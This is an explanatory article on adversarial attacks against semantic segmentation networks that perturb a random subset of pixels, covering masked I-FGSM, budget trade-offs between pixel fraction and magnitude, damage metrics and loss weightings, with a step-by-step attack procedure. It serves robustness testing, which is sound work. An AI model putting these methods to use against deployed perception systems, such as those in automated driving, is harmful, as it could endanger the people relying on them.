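# Attacks on semantic segmentation that alter only a random subset of pixels

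## Semantic segmentation and three ways to limit an attacker

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, car or person. The output is a label map the same size as the image. Engineers use these maps in automated driving, video surveillance and robotics, where a system must identify what is in front of the camera and exactly where it is.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input image, computed by an attacker to make the network's output wrong. Every test limits this change, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace the image with another one. Researchers have mostly let the attacker alter either every pixel by an amount too small to notice or one patch of the image. Less often, they let the attacker alter only a small share of the pixels, scattered at random over the image. How much of the label map can an attacker corrupt under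 this third limit, and what should testers conclude from the answer?

### From probabilities to a loss

For every pixel, the network computes a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. With 19 classes and an image of 1024 by 512 pixels, it computes almost ten million probabilities to produce 524,288 labels.

During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the ground truth, a label map that human annotators drew. The usual penalty for one pixel is the cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is close to 0 when the network is nearly certain of the right class, 0.69 when that class gets a probability of one half, and 4.6 at a probability of 1%. The loss for the whole image is the average over its pixels:

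L(x, y) = (1/N) · Σᵢ CE(f(x)ᵢ, yᵢ)

Here x is the image, y the ground-truth label map, N the number of pixels, f(x)ᵢ the network's probabilities at pixel i, yᵢ the true class there, CE the cross-entropy, and Σᵢ a sum over all pixels. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce L. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, trained one of the first prominent segmentation networks with such a per-pixel loss, leaving out pixels that annotators had marked as ambiguous or difficult.

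Because the loss is a sum of small classification problems, researchers could adapt attacks on image classifiers with few changes. Segmentation is still harder to attack, because a classifier attack has to change only one label, while a segmentation attack needs a single perturbation that satisfies many such conditions at once. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) count one condition per pixel, which makes more than two million for an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels.

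### The gradient sign attack, in one step and in many

Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this with little computation.

Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 255 and that the attacker may change none of them by more than ε, the magnitude. Write δ for the perturbation, an array of the same shape as the image. Close to the original image the loss is roughly linear in the changes:

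L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σⱼ gⱼ · δⱼ

The index j runs over all colour values, three per pixel, and gⱼ is the rate at which the loss rises as colour value j rises. One term of the sum can add at most ε · |gⱼ|, and it does so when δⱼ has size ε and the same sign as gⱼ. Making this choice for every j gives the attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL is the list of all the gⱼ, and sign replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses, computes the whole gradient.

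Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear approximation to explain why tiny changes do so much damage. If there are n colour values and the average size of gⱼ is m, the loss rises by ε · m · n. The limit ε is fixed, but n can be in the millions, so the rise can be large even when ε is small. If the attacker can change only a random 1% of the pixels, the loss rises on average by about 1% as much, as long as the linear approximation holds.

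How well it holds is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption on trained networks and found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. That is a reason to distrust a single large step. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it as the "basic iterative method":

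x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The subscript t counts the steps and α is the step size. The clip function moves any colour value that is more than ε from its original back to the edge of the permitted range, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb, so that values could reach the edge of the permitted range without too much computation. A similar method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes the same steps from a random starting point within the range.

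Adding steps does not always make an attack stronger. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) ran single-step and iterated attacks against a range of segmentation networks, and even ε = 0.25 caused some errors in all of them. A single FGSM step with ε = 32 left PSPNet, a widely used network, with 2.5% of its normal accuracy score on street scenes and 27.9% on general photographs. At high ε on the street scenes, single steps appeared to do better than iterated ones, which Arnab and colleagues suspected was due to a property of the dataset. A tester can run both with little extra effort.

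As written, the formulas describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the label map that the network should produce, replaces y with it, and subtracts the step instead of adding it to reduce the loss against that map.

Both forms also need the gradient, so they require a white-box attacker, who has access to the network's architecture and weights. A decision-based attacker can only submit images and see the labels that come back, and so has to find useful changes by trial and error.

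### One mask for three kinds of limit

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, wrote the attacked image in a form that covers all the limits at once:

x′ = x + M ⊙ δ, with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

The perturbation mask M has a 1 at each pixel the attacker may alter and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The pixel fraction p is the number of ones in M divided by N.

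In a full-image attack, M consists of ones, p is 1, and ε must be small for the changes to go unnoticed. In a patch attack, the ones fill a single contiguous region, usually a rectangle, and ε can be as high as 255, as with a sticker whose colours the attacker chooses freely. In a random-subset attack, the ones are scattered over the image. A random draw fixes M before the attack starts, and the attacker computes only the colour changes. In an optimised sparse attack, the ones are also scattered, but the attacker searches for the best positions as well. Work on optimised sparse attacks often uses an ℓ0 budget, which caps the number of altered pixels but not the size of each change. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026), for instance, sets the colour channels of the chosen pixels to either 0 or 255.

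Attacks have long traded the number of pixels they change against the size of each change. Kurakin and colleagues contrasted their own attack, which changed every pixel slightly, with earlier work on face recognition in which the attacker could recolour only the frame of a pair of glasses, but by a large amount.

Adding the mask to I-FGSM takes one extra multiplication:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · M ⊙ sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

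The mask applies only to the image. The loss L still averages over all N pixels of the label map, so the gradient at an alterable pixel sums that pixel's influence on every label it can reach. Nakka and Salzmann use a second map, the fooling mask, to mark the pixels whose labels should change, and in their indirect attacks the two masks do not overlap. An attacker who wants the whole label map wrong sets the fooling mask to 1 everywhere.

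### Counting the damage

Two measures recur. The attack pixel success rate (APSR) is the share of pixels whose predicted label differs from the ground truth:

APSR = (number of pixels with predicted label ≠ true label) / N

A network that mislabels 5% of a clean image therefore has an APSR of 5% before any attack, and a tester should report that starting value next to the result. During the attack, Song and colleagues instead count a pixel as a success if its predicted label differs from the network's prediction on the clean image, so their score starts at zero. If the attack changes a pixel's label from wrong to right, APSR falls and their score rises.

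Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the standard accuracy score for segmentation. For a single class,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels that the network correctly gives to the class, FP those that it wrongly gives to the class, and FN those that it misses. If a network finds 80 of the 100 pixels that show a person and also labels 20 pixels of pavement as person, the IoU for the class is 80/120, or 67%. The mIoU is the average over classes. Attack papers often give the drop from the clean value, ΔmIoU, which cannot exceed the clean mIoU itself.

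APSR weights errors by area, whereas mIoU gives a rare class as much weight as the road. If people cover 1% of the pixels and have an IoU of 67%, an attack that erases them all from the label map adds at most one point to APSR but, with 19 classes, takes about 3.5 points off the mIoU. APSR is the more direct measure for an attack meant to ruin most of the label map, but it gives little information about which objects have disappeared.

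Nearly all the relevant experiments use one of two image collections, Cityscapes or Pascal VOC. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cityscapes, which has 5,000 finely labelled street scenes of 2048 by 1024 pixels, mostly from German cities. Evaluation uses 19 classes, and 500 of the images are for validation. Pascal VOC consists of photographs from the internet and has 21 classes, including background.

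Some pixels in both collections have no label, and evaluators exclude them, so N in the formula for APSR should count only labelled pixels. Image size also affects the pixel count. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of memory to compute the gradient of one network on a full-size Cityscapes image, and many experimenters halve the height and width first. This leaves a quarter of the pixels, so 1% of the image is about 5,200 pixels instead of about 21,000.

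### From whole-image noise to scattered pixels

The first attacks on segmentation let the attacker change every pixel. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) aimed to remove pedestrians from Cityscapes label maps. For each image they made a target map in which every person pixel took the class of the nearest non-person pixel, then ran targeted I-FGSM. With ε at about 10, they hid over 85% of the person pixels and left over 97% of the background unchanged. They also tried an early form of masking, in which they computed the noise for the whole image and then kept only the part that lay on the people. This could still hide most person pixels, though fewer at small ε. Unlike the mask in a random-subset attack, this one covered the objects under attack and was applied only after the optimisation.

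Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, computed a single noise pattern for all images. They chose the label map of an arbitrary street scene as the target and trained the pattern on 2,975 Cityscapes images. When they added it to validation images not used in training, the attacked network gave 91.0% of the pixels the target's label at ε = 10, and 60.9% at ε = 2. The same pattern reduced the IoU of PSPNet, a network with a different design, from 75.8% to 8.8%, but did not make it output the target scene.

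Metzen and colleagues did not assume that such patterns exist. The receptive field of an output pixel is the part of the input image that can influence its label, and the fields of different output pixels largely overlap. The attacker therefore cannot choose a separate perturbation for each label, and a change that helps at one pixel may hurt at another. Metzen and colleagues therefore dropped from the loss any pixel that already had the desired label with a confidence above 75%, so that the remaining pixels determined the next step.

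Patch attacks came later, when Nakka and Salzmann objected that nobody can add noise to every pixel of a real street. They showed that changing less than 1% of the image could alter labels well outside the changed region. Attacks on scattered pixels have received even less attention. In *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Maag and Fischer ran one short experiment that altered a random subset of pixels instead of a patch. (This is Asja Fischer; the 2017 work on pedestrians is Volker Fischer's.) Song and colleagues wrote in 2026 that decision-based sparse attacks on segmentation had received little study.

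Full-image attacks became much stronger than I-FGSM. Rony and colleagues got at least 99% of the labelled pixels wrong on Cityscapes with changes that averaged, across images, less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. They consider FGSM a rough measure that makes networks look more robust than they are. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, concluded that the attacks available to them also overestimated robustness. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found that different networks are often vulnerable to different attacks, so a test needs several. These results concern attackers who may alter every pixel, but the warning probably also applies to attacks on scattered pixels. If a masked I-FGSM attack fails, the cause may be the optimiser rather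 than the budget.

Drawing the pixels at random is a separate limit on the attacker. An attacker who can choose the pixels could pick the same ones as any random draw, so for the same p and ε the best chosen set does at least as much damage as a random one. A high APSR from random pixels therefore shows that the network is also vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the pixels well, but a low APSR doesn't rule out that better-placed pixels would do more damage.

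## Setting the budget: how many pixels, and how far each may change

A random-subset attack needs two limits before it starts: the fraction p of pixels it may change and the maximum change ε to each one. A larger value of one can partly make up for a smaller value of the other. For image classifiers, a simple rule predicts how much larger ε must be when p is smaller.

### The linear case

As long as the loss is linear in the changes, a colour value with gradient gⱼ can raise it by at most ε · |gⱼ|. Write S for the set of colour values that the mask lets the attacker change. The most the attacker can gain is then

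gain(S) = ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ|, with j running over S

If every pixel has the same chance p of being in the mask, each |gⱼ| enters this sum with probability p. The average over many draws is therefore

average gain = p · ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ|, with j now running over all colour values

A full-image attack with magnitude ε′ gains ε′ · Σⱼ |gⱼ|, which equals the random-subset attack's average gain of p · ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ| when ε′ = p · ε. Attacking a random 5% of the pixels therefore has 5% of the full effect on average, and an attacker can make up the difference by multiplying ε by 20.

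This average holds for any pattern of gradients, but the pattern determines how much the gain varies from draw to draw. In an image of 1024 by 512 pixels, p = 1% selects 5,243 pixels. If the standard deviation of the gradients across pixels is three times their mean, the gain varies by about 4% between draws. If only 50 pixels in the image had nonzero gradients, about 60% of draws would miss all of them and gain nothing.

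The exchange rate also depends on how the tester measures the size of a change. So far ε has limited the largest change to any colour value (the maximum norm). Under the Euclidean norm, ε instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker then does best by making each change proportional to its gradient, which gives a gain of ε√(Σ_{j∈S} gⱼ²). A random draw keeps a fraction p of the squared gradients' sum on average, so it keeps about √p of the gain.

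Both are cases of one formula. If the limit applies to the norm of order r, (Σⱼ |δⱼ|ʳ)^(1/r) ≤ ε, then a random fraction p keeps about p^(1/q) of the effect, where 1/r + 1/q = 1. The maximum norm has r = ∞ and q = 1, and the Euclidean norm has r = q = 2. At r = 1, where the limit applies to the sum of all absolute changes, the exponent 1/q is zero and the argument fails. An attacker under that limit would put the whole budget on the colour value with the largest gradient, so the gain depends on the largest gradient in the random subset.

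### Tests on image classifiers

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derived this formula for a linear classifier with two classes, then tested it on real networks. They attacked a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, a larger one trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they drew a new random set of colour values, let a projected-gradient attack change only those, and recorded whether the network's label was wrong. They repeated this for 32 attack magnitudes and 32 set sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for eight of each on ImageNet.

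When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against ε under the maximum norm, each set size gave a separate curve, but the curves almost coincided when plotted against ε · p. Under the Euclidean norm, the curves almost coincided when plotted against ε · √p. On MNIST they also drew random subspaces, in which the attacker may move the image only along a limited number of random directions, each of which changes many pixels at once. The results were similar. The fit was poor only under the norm of order 1, where success fell at the largest budgets, which made them suspect their optimiser.

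On ImageNet, success fell markedly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the colour values. That threshold may not hold in other tests, because if success depends only on ε · p, doubling ε halves the fraction at which success starts to fall. Thresholds also vary widely between attacks on classifiers. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) confined attacks to localised masks instead of random pixels. PGD's success dropped from 100% with the whole image available to 36% at a mask setting of 0.25. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which can make larger changes when it has fewer pixels because its magnitude isn't fixed, stayed between 72% and 88% at every setting. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites an attack called SimBA that succeeded on over 98.6% of ImageNet images after changing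 as few as 1,665 random colour values out of about 150,000, or roughly 1%.

Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes, their attack never reached the edge of the permitted range, so the real budget was well below the nominal ε. This problem could spoil any test of this kind. They fixed it by treating the steps as a random walk and choosing the step size η accordingly. After T steps in random directions, a colour value has typically moved about η · √T, and the furthest-moved of d values has gone a few times as far. They chose η so that this furthest value would reach ε, then doubled η to be safe. With their 16 steps and all the colour values of an ImageNet image, η comes to about 0.11 · ε.

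Kurakin and colleagues' rule for the number of I-FGSM steps gives few spare steps when ε is large. At ε = 32 it gives 36 steps of size 1. A colour value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit of 32, but one that takes three steps in the wrong direction ends at most 30 from its original value. If the signs were random, a value would typically end only 6 away. A tester should therefore report how far the altered pixels actually moved alongside ε.

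### The earlier result for Euclidean distance

The √p rule is older. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied how far an image must move, in Euclidean distance, before a classifier changes its label. If the attacker must stay within a random subspace of m dimensions out of d, the shortest such move is about √(d/m) times as long as when the attacker can go in any direction. With m at 1% of d, the change must be about 10 times as large, which may still be too small to notice.

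The shortest path to a flat decision boundary runs along the gradient. A random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space contains only a part of the gradient, with about √(m/d) of its length, so an attacker confined to that subspace has to go about √(d/m) times as far. Fawzi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on this distance for linear classifiers. The bounds hold with high probability and come close to the √(d/m) estimate once m is a few hundred.

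Real classifiers have curved boundaries, and the proof covers these only if the curvature is small. The permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to m/d, because an attacker with fewer dimensions has to move the image further to reach the boundary, which must stay nearly flat over that longer distance. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries rather than measuring the curvature directly. The slices looked flat except where several classes met. They also tested the prediction on four pairs of network and dataset, with 1,000 random images each. The measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one, even at m/d = 1/100. Single draws varied more on small images. At m/d = 1/100, the standard deviation was 0.34 for MNIST, where only about eight dimensions remained, and 0.06 to 0.08 for the two ImageNet networks.

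The factors √(1/p) for Euclidean distance and 1/p for the maximum norm describe the same attack. Suppose the attacker goes from the full image to 5% of the pixels and raises ε by a factor of 20. The Euclidean length of the change grows by a factor of only √20, or about 4.5, because fewer values change. The sum of all absolute changes stays the same. Under the ε · p rule, then, the total amount of change matters, however many pixels share it.

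Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested a similar idea on classifiers. They fixed the total absolute change, capped the change to any single colour value, and let the attack choose which values to change. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of 32 or less on the 0 to 255 scale kept a median of 97% of the attack's success, while the median peak change fell by 80%. The attacks spread the same total over more colour values. Results were more mixed for classifiers trained to resist attacks. The experiment supports the idea that the total matters, but it doesn't test what happens when positions are random, because these attacks chose their positions.

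### Converting one budget into another

The rule lets us compare attacks that otherwise look unrelated. Assuming the linear case holds, the table shows the ε at which an attack on a random subset of pixels matches a full-image attack.

| Full-image ε | Subset ε at p = 10% | Subset ε at p = 5% | Subset ε at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.6 | 16 | 32 | 160 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | out of range (400) |
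| 8 | 80 | 160 | out of range (800) |

At p = 5%, ε = 4 on the full image corresponds to ε = 80 on the subset, and ε = 32 on the subset corresponds to only ε = 1.6 on the full image. A large ε can therefore be a modest budget when only a few pixels may change, so testers should take p into account when comparing ε between attacks.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so none can change by more than 255. These limits also weaken the attack when ε is much smaller. A dark pixel with a value of 30 can go down by only 30, even if ε is 80. If colour values were spread evenly over the scale, the average available change at ε = 80 would be about 67, and the equivalent full-image magnitude would fall from 4 to about 3.4. At ε = 32, the average available change would be only about 2 less than ε.

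*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) tested an attack without this ceiling. The attacker changed one random pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, and could push its value far outside the valid range. At the largest setting, almost 80% of randomly picked pixels could each change the label on their own. An ordinary image file can't hold such a value, so the result is weak evidence about real attacks, but it fits the idea that a large enough change can make up for a tiny p.

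### How far the rule applies to segmentation

All these experiments attacked classifiers. The linear derivation also applies to segmentation, because the segmentation loss is a single number too, and changing only a random subset of pixels keeps a fraction p of the first-order rise in that loss. But the attacker wants wrong labels, and the average loss can also rise at pixels that were already mislabeled.

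An attacker who alters few pixels also has few values to work with when trying to make most labels wrong. An image of 1024 by 512 pixels has about 1.57 million colour values, three for each label. At p = 5% the attacker controls about 78,600 of them, or one for every six or seven labels. Each altered value must then affect many labels at once, which worsens the conflicts between labels that Metzen and colleagues described. The rule may therefore overrate the subset attack, since a smaller p reduces both the number of independent choices and the total change, and a larger ε makes up only for the reduced total change.

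If the rule held for segmentation, attacking a random 5% of the pixels with ε = 20 should be enough to match Rony and colleagues' full-image attack, whose magnitude averaged less than 1.

The rule seems to be untested on segmentation or any other dense prediction task. Maag and Fischer tried several values of the magnitude ε, including 16 and 32, but always altered as many pixels as the patch attack they compared against. Their results can show that a larger ε helps, but not how much larger it must be to make up for altering fewer pixels.

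A direct test would hold ε · p constant and compare APSR. With ε · p = 0.8, a tester could run p = 1% with ε = 80, 2.5% with ε = 32, 5% with ε = 16 and 10% with ε = 8, plus a full-image attack with ε = 0.8. Similar APSR values across these runs would support the rule. If APSR fell steadily as p decreased, that would show that the number of pixels matters beyond its effect on ε · p. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) describes another method, so far used with full-image attacks, that fixes the share of pixels that must be misclassified and searches for the smallest magnitude that achieves it. Under the rule, that magnitude should double whenever p halves.

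Godfrey and colleagues drew single colour values, whereas a random-subset attack draws whole pixels with all three channels. The average gain is the same, but drawing single values affects more pixels. A random 5% of the colour values touches about 14% of the pixels, because each pixel has three values that could be drawn. The three channels of a pixel probably have similar gradients, so results for whole pixels should vary somewhat more from draw to draw.

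The rule also describes only averages. Dohmatob and colleagues point out that changes within a subspace at right angles to the gradient bring the attacker no closer to the boundary, however large they are. Random draws rarely come near this extreme, but an average can still hide a sharp threshold. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) includes an idealised case in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are equally helpful and the rest are not helpful, and an attack on 20 pixels needs at least 10 helpful ones to succeed. A random draw of 20 contains about one. The average effect is proportional to p, as in the linear case, but random draws almost never succeed, while an attacker who can find the helpful pixels succeeds easily. Testing a network therefore means running several masks per image and reporting the spread and the worst result along with the mean.

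### Budgets with free colours

An ℓ0 budget limits only the number of altered pixels. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its three channels has changed, and let the attacker give it any valid colour. The attacker usually chooses the positions too, which gives it more freedom than a random draw. Even with the same random mask, an attacker that can use any valid colour is stronger than one limited to ε = 16 or 32.

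An attacker who can choose colours freely can produce any image that is possible with ε = 32, so the best attack with free colours does at least as much damage. A linear approximation gives a rough estimate of the difference. A colour value v can fall by v or rise by 255 − v, and these average 127.5 for any v. If the gradient is positive as often as negative, free colours therefore have about the same effect as ε = 127.5. That is about four times the effect of ε = 32 and eight times that of ε = 16, although the linear approximation is least reliable for changes this large.

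On an example image from Croce and Hein, an attack that could give pixels any colour changed the classifier's label by altering 0.04% of them, whereas an attack that also limited the size of each change altered 2.7%, nearly 70 times as many. On segmentation, Song and colleagues' decision-based attack reduced PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes from 79% to 6% by setting about 3.5% of the pixels to extreme colours. It also searched for which pixels to change, so the extreme colours explain only part of the drop.

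Allowing larger changes to each pixel does not always make an attack more successful in a test. In one of Shirian and colleagues' runs, an attack on a vision transformer succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 67.3% with a cap of 4. A perfect optimiser would do at least as well without the cap, so the difference must come from the search. A tester with an ℓ0 budget should therefore also run the attack with smaller magnitude limits on the same mask and keep the most damaging result. The limit has to apply during the attack. When Shirian and colleagues ran an attack without a cap and clipped the changes afterwards, it kept up to 88 percentage points less of its success than one that applied the cap at every step.

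Testers should also state whether the pixel budget applies to each image or only to the average over a dataset. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that some earlier attacks met their budget only on average, so they could change more pixels in difficult images. A strict limit per image fits most real threats better, because an attacker cannot use one image's unused allowance on another.

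### Which threats match which budget

An attacker who can edit image files, or the data between the camera and the network, can set a pixel to any colour. If nobody looks at the images, the natural budget leaves the colours unrestricted. A small limit ε on how far each pixel may change makes sense only if the attacker wants to avoid notice, which is hard with scattered pixels. Croce and Hein argue that a single limit for the whole image has to be very small, because almost any speck shows up against a plain sky. They instead let the limit vary with the local texture and allowed no change where the colour is uniform. Their attack was nearly invisible, but it succeeded on only 50 to 70% of images with standard classifiers. Random positions make hiding harder still, since some of the chosen pixels will fall on uniform areas such as sky.

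The restriction to random pixels is more plausible for an attacker who has access to only part of the input than for one who can edit the whole file. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a system that combines several kinds of data, where an attacker might control 50 of 500 input values without choosing which ones. For a single camera image, the random mask is mainly a way to test how little access an attack needs.

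Faulty sensor pixels fit the random positions much better. Song and colleagues mention hot and dead pixels, which stay bright or dark whatever the scene, and Croce and Hein also interpret the ℓ0 budget as a test of pixel failure. Such pixels can take extreme values, so a small ε would be the wrong limit. But no one chooses their colours to cause errors. In the linear case, changes with random signs are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. With 78,600 altered colour values and equal gradients, their typical effect is about 1/280 of the effect an attacker could achieve with changes of the same size. A random-subset attack with free colours therefore gives a worst case for sensor faults, and a tester who wants the expected damage should also run the same masks with random, black and white pixels.

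Attacks that use objects in the scene need a different mask. Croce and Hein mention stickers and dirt on a windshield as examples of large local changes, but a sticker covers a connected area, and even specks of dirt usually cover groups of neighbouring pixels. A sticker also covers different pixels in every frame as the camera moves. It is still reasonable to let the attacker choose any colour a printer can produce, but the altered pixels should form one or more solid regions, as in a patch attack.

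## Running the attack on a random subset of pixels

Maag and Fischer seem to have run the only direct test of a random-subset attack on segmentation. They mainly wanted a better loss for attacks on segmentation networks, and they tried their new losses on full-image attacks before using the best one on a random subset of pixels. The subset experiment takes up one short subsection and one chart, and the abstract of the version they published at a 2024 computer vision conference doesn't mention it.

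### The attack step by step

The attack is I-FGSM with a fixed random mask. Maag and Fischer describe it in words and print no separate formula, but their description amounts to the masked update from the first section, with their own loss L⁰ in place of L:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · M ⊙ sign(∇ₓL⁰(xₜ, y)))

L⁰ is the confidence-masked loss, defined below. Its superscript has nothing to do with an ℓ0 budget. To run the attack, a tester

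1. draws the required number of pixels at random, without repeats, and sets M to 1 there and to 0 everywhere else;
2. runs the network on the current image and computes the loss over all output pixels, whether or not the attacker may alter them;
3. runs one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every colour value in the image;
4. moves each colour value in the subset by α in the direction of its gradient's sign;
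5. clips the altered values so that they stay within ε of the originals and between 0 and 255;
6. goes back to step 2 with the same mask until the steps run out.

The mask has to stay the same at every step of the attack. A program that drew a new random 5% of the pixels at each of 20 steps would alter about 64% of them by the end.

The step and the clipping must also use the original colour scale. Many networks first subtract an average colour and divide by a standard deviation, which for photographs is often near 58. A step of 1 applied after this rescaling would change colours by about 58 levels.

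Maag and Fischer used a step size of α = 1 and set the number of steps by Kurakin and colleagues' rule, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. With this step size, colour values stay whole numbers, so the tester can save the attacked image in a lossless format without rounding away part of the attack.

Altering fewer pixels doesn't save time, since the backward pass still covers the whole image. The run times for full-image I-FGSM should also apply to the subset attack. On BiSeNet, a network designed for real-time use, 20 steps took 0.56 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A40 graphics card. Going from 10 steps to 20 added 0.2 seconds, so 36 steps would take about 0.9 seconds.

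### Why a plain average wastes effort

The loss L averages the cross-entropy over all pixels, and pixels with wrong labels dominate its gradient. At each pixel, the network computes a raw score for every class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the true class has probability q, a small drop in its raw score raises the pixel's cross-entropy by 1 − q times the size of the drop.

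The factor 1 − q is thus the pixel's weight in the attack. A pixel that the network labels correctly with q = 0.999 has a weight of 0.001. A pixel that is already badly wrong, with q = 0.02, has a weight of 0.98, as much as 980 of the correct pixels together. Lowering the probability of a wrong pixel's true class from 1% to 0.01% adds another 4.6 to the cross-entropy, but the attacker gains nothing because the pixel is already mislabeled.

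Several groups have encountered this problem. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes how it led to the SegPGD attack. SegPGD's designers thought ordinary PGD needs many steps on segmentation because wrongly classified pixels dominate the gradient, which makes the attack slow to affect correctly classified pixels, whose loss is small. SegPGD weights the two groups of pixels separately and changes the weights as the attack proceeds. It produces stronger attacks than PGD with the same number of steps.

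The problem also affects patch attacks. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found in early tests that wrong pixels drowned out the correct ones. They computed one gradient for each group, scaled both to length 1 and mixed them:

g = γ · g_correct / ‖g_correct‖₂ + (1 − γ) · g_wrong / ‖g_wrong‖₂

In their preferred version, γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that the network still labels correctly. The attack therefore starts by creating new errors and later shifts to strengthening existing ones. On the ICNet network, every value of γ that Nesti and colleagues tried produced a stronger patch than plain cross-entropy. When they trained the patch for varying positions and sizes, their loss levelled off after almost 25 passes through the training images. Plain cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200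 passes, which took nearly six hours.

### Two ways to weight the loss

Maag and Fischer keep a single gradient and multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by a weight. They try two kinds of weight, one that favours uncertain pixels and one that removes pixels where the attack has already succeeded.

The first follows from geometry. If the network were linear, the distance from an image to the point where one pixel's label changes from the predicted class a to another class b would be

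distance = (p_a − p_b) / ‖∇ₓ(p_a − p_b)‖₂

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two classes at that pixel. With a limited budget, it makes sense to concentrate on pixels where this distance is short. The denominator is expensive, because it needs a separate backward pass for every output pixel. The probabilities in the numerator are already available, so Maag and Fischer built their weights from those alone. Their main version uses the entropy E, which is 0 when the network is certain of one class and grows as the probability spreads over several:

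Lᴱ(x, y) = (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(Eᵢ) · CE(f(x)ᵢ, yᵢ), with Eᵢ = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c

The inner sum is over the classes c at pixel i. With natural logarithms and 19 classes, the weight exp(E) ranges from 1, when the prediction puts all probability on one class, to 19, when it spreads probability evenly over all classes.

They also tried three simpler measures on the DeepLabv3+ network and Cityscapes: the gap between the two highest probabilities, the gap between the highest and the lowest, and the average gap between the highest and all the others. The choice made little difference, though the gap between the top two did worst overall and entropy was slightly better than the rest for I-FGSM. The other two measures gave almost equal results, as expected, since both are close to the highest probability, h. With 19 classes, the average gap is h − (1 − h)/18, and the gap to the lowest class is h minus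 a number that is usually close to zero.

The second weighting is the confidence-masked loss:

L⁰(x, y) = (1/N) · Σᵢ wᵢ · CE(f(x)ᵢ, yᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is 0 if the network gives pixel i a wrong label with a probability of at least 75%, and 1 otherwise. Metzen and colleagues' targeted attack uses the same threshold.

Here is how both weightings treat three pixels that all show road, in a simplified network with three classes:

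| Pixel | Road | Pavement | Car | Pull (1 − q) | Entropy | Weight in Lᴱ | Weight in L⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, confident | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1 |
| B: wrong, by a narrow margin | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 1 |
| C: wrong, confident | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 1.26 | 0 |

Under the plain loss, C accounts for 60% of the total pull and A for only 6%, although A is the one pixel whose label the attacker still has to change. The entropy weights reduce C's share to 46%, but the gain goes to B, and A falls to 5%. Under the confidence-masked loss, C drops out and A's share rises to 15%. (The entropy figures treat the weight as a constant when taking the gradient. A program that also differentiates the weight would give somewhat different shares.)

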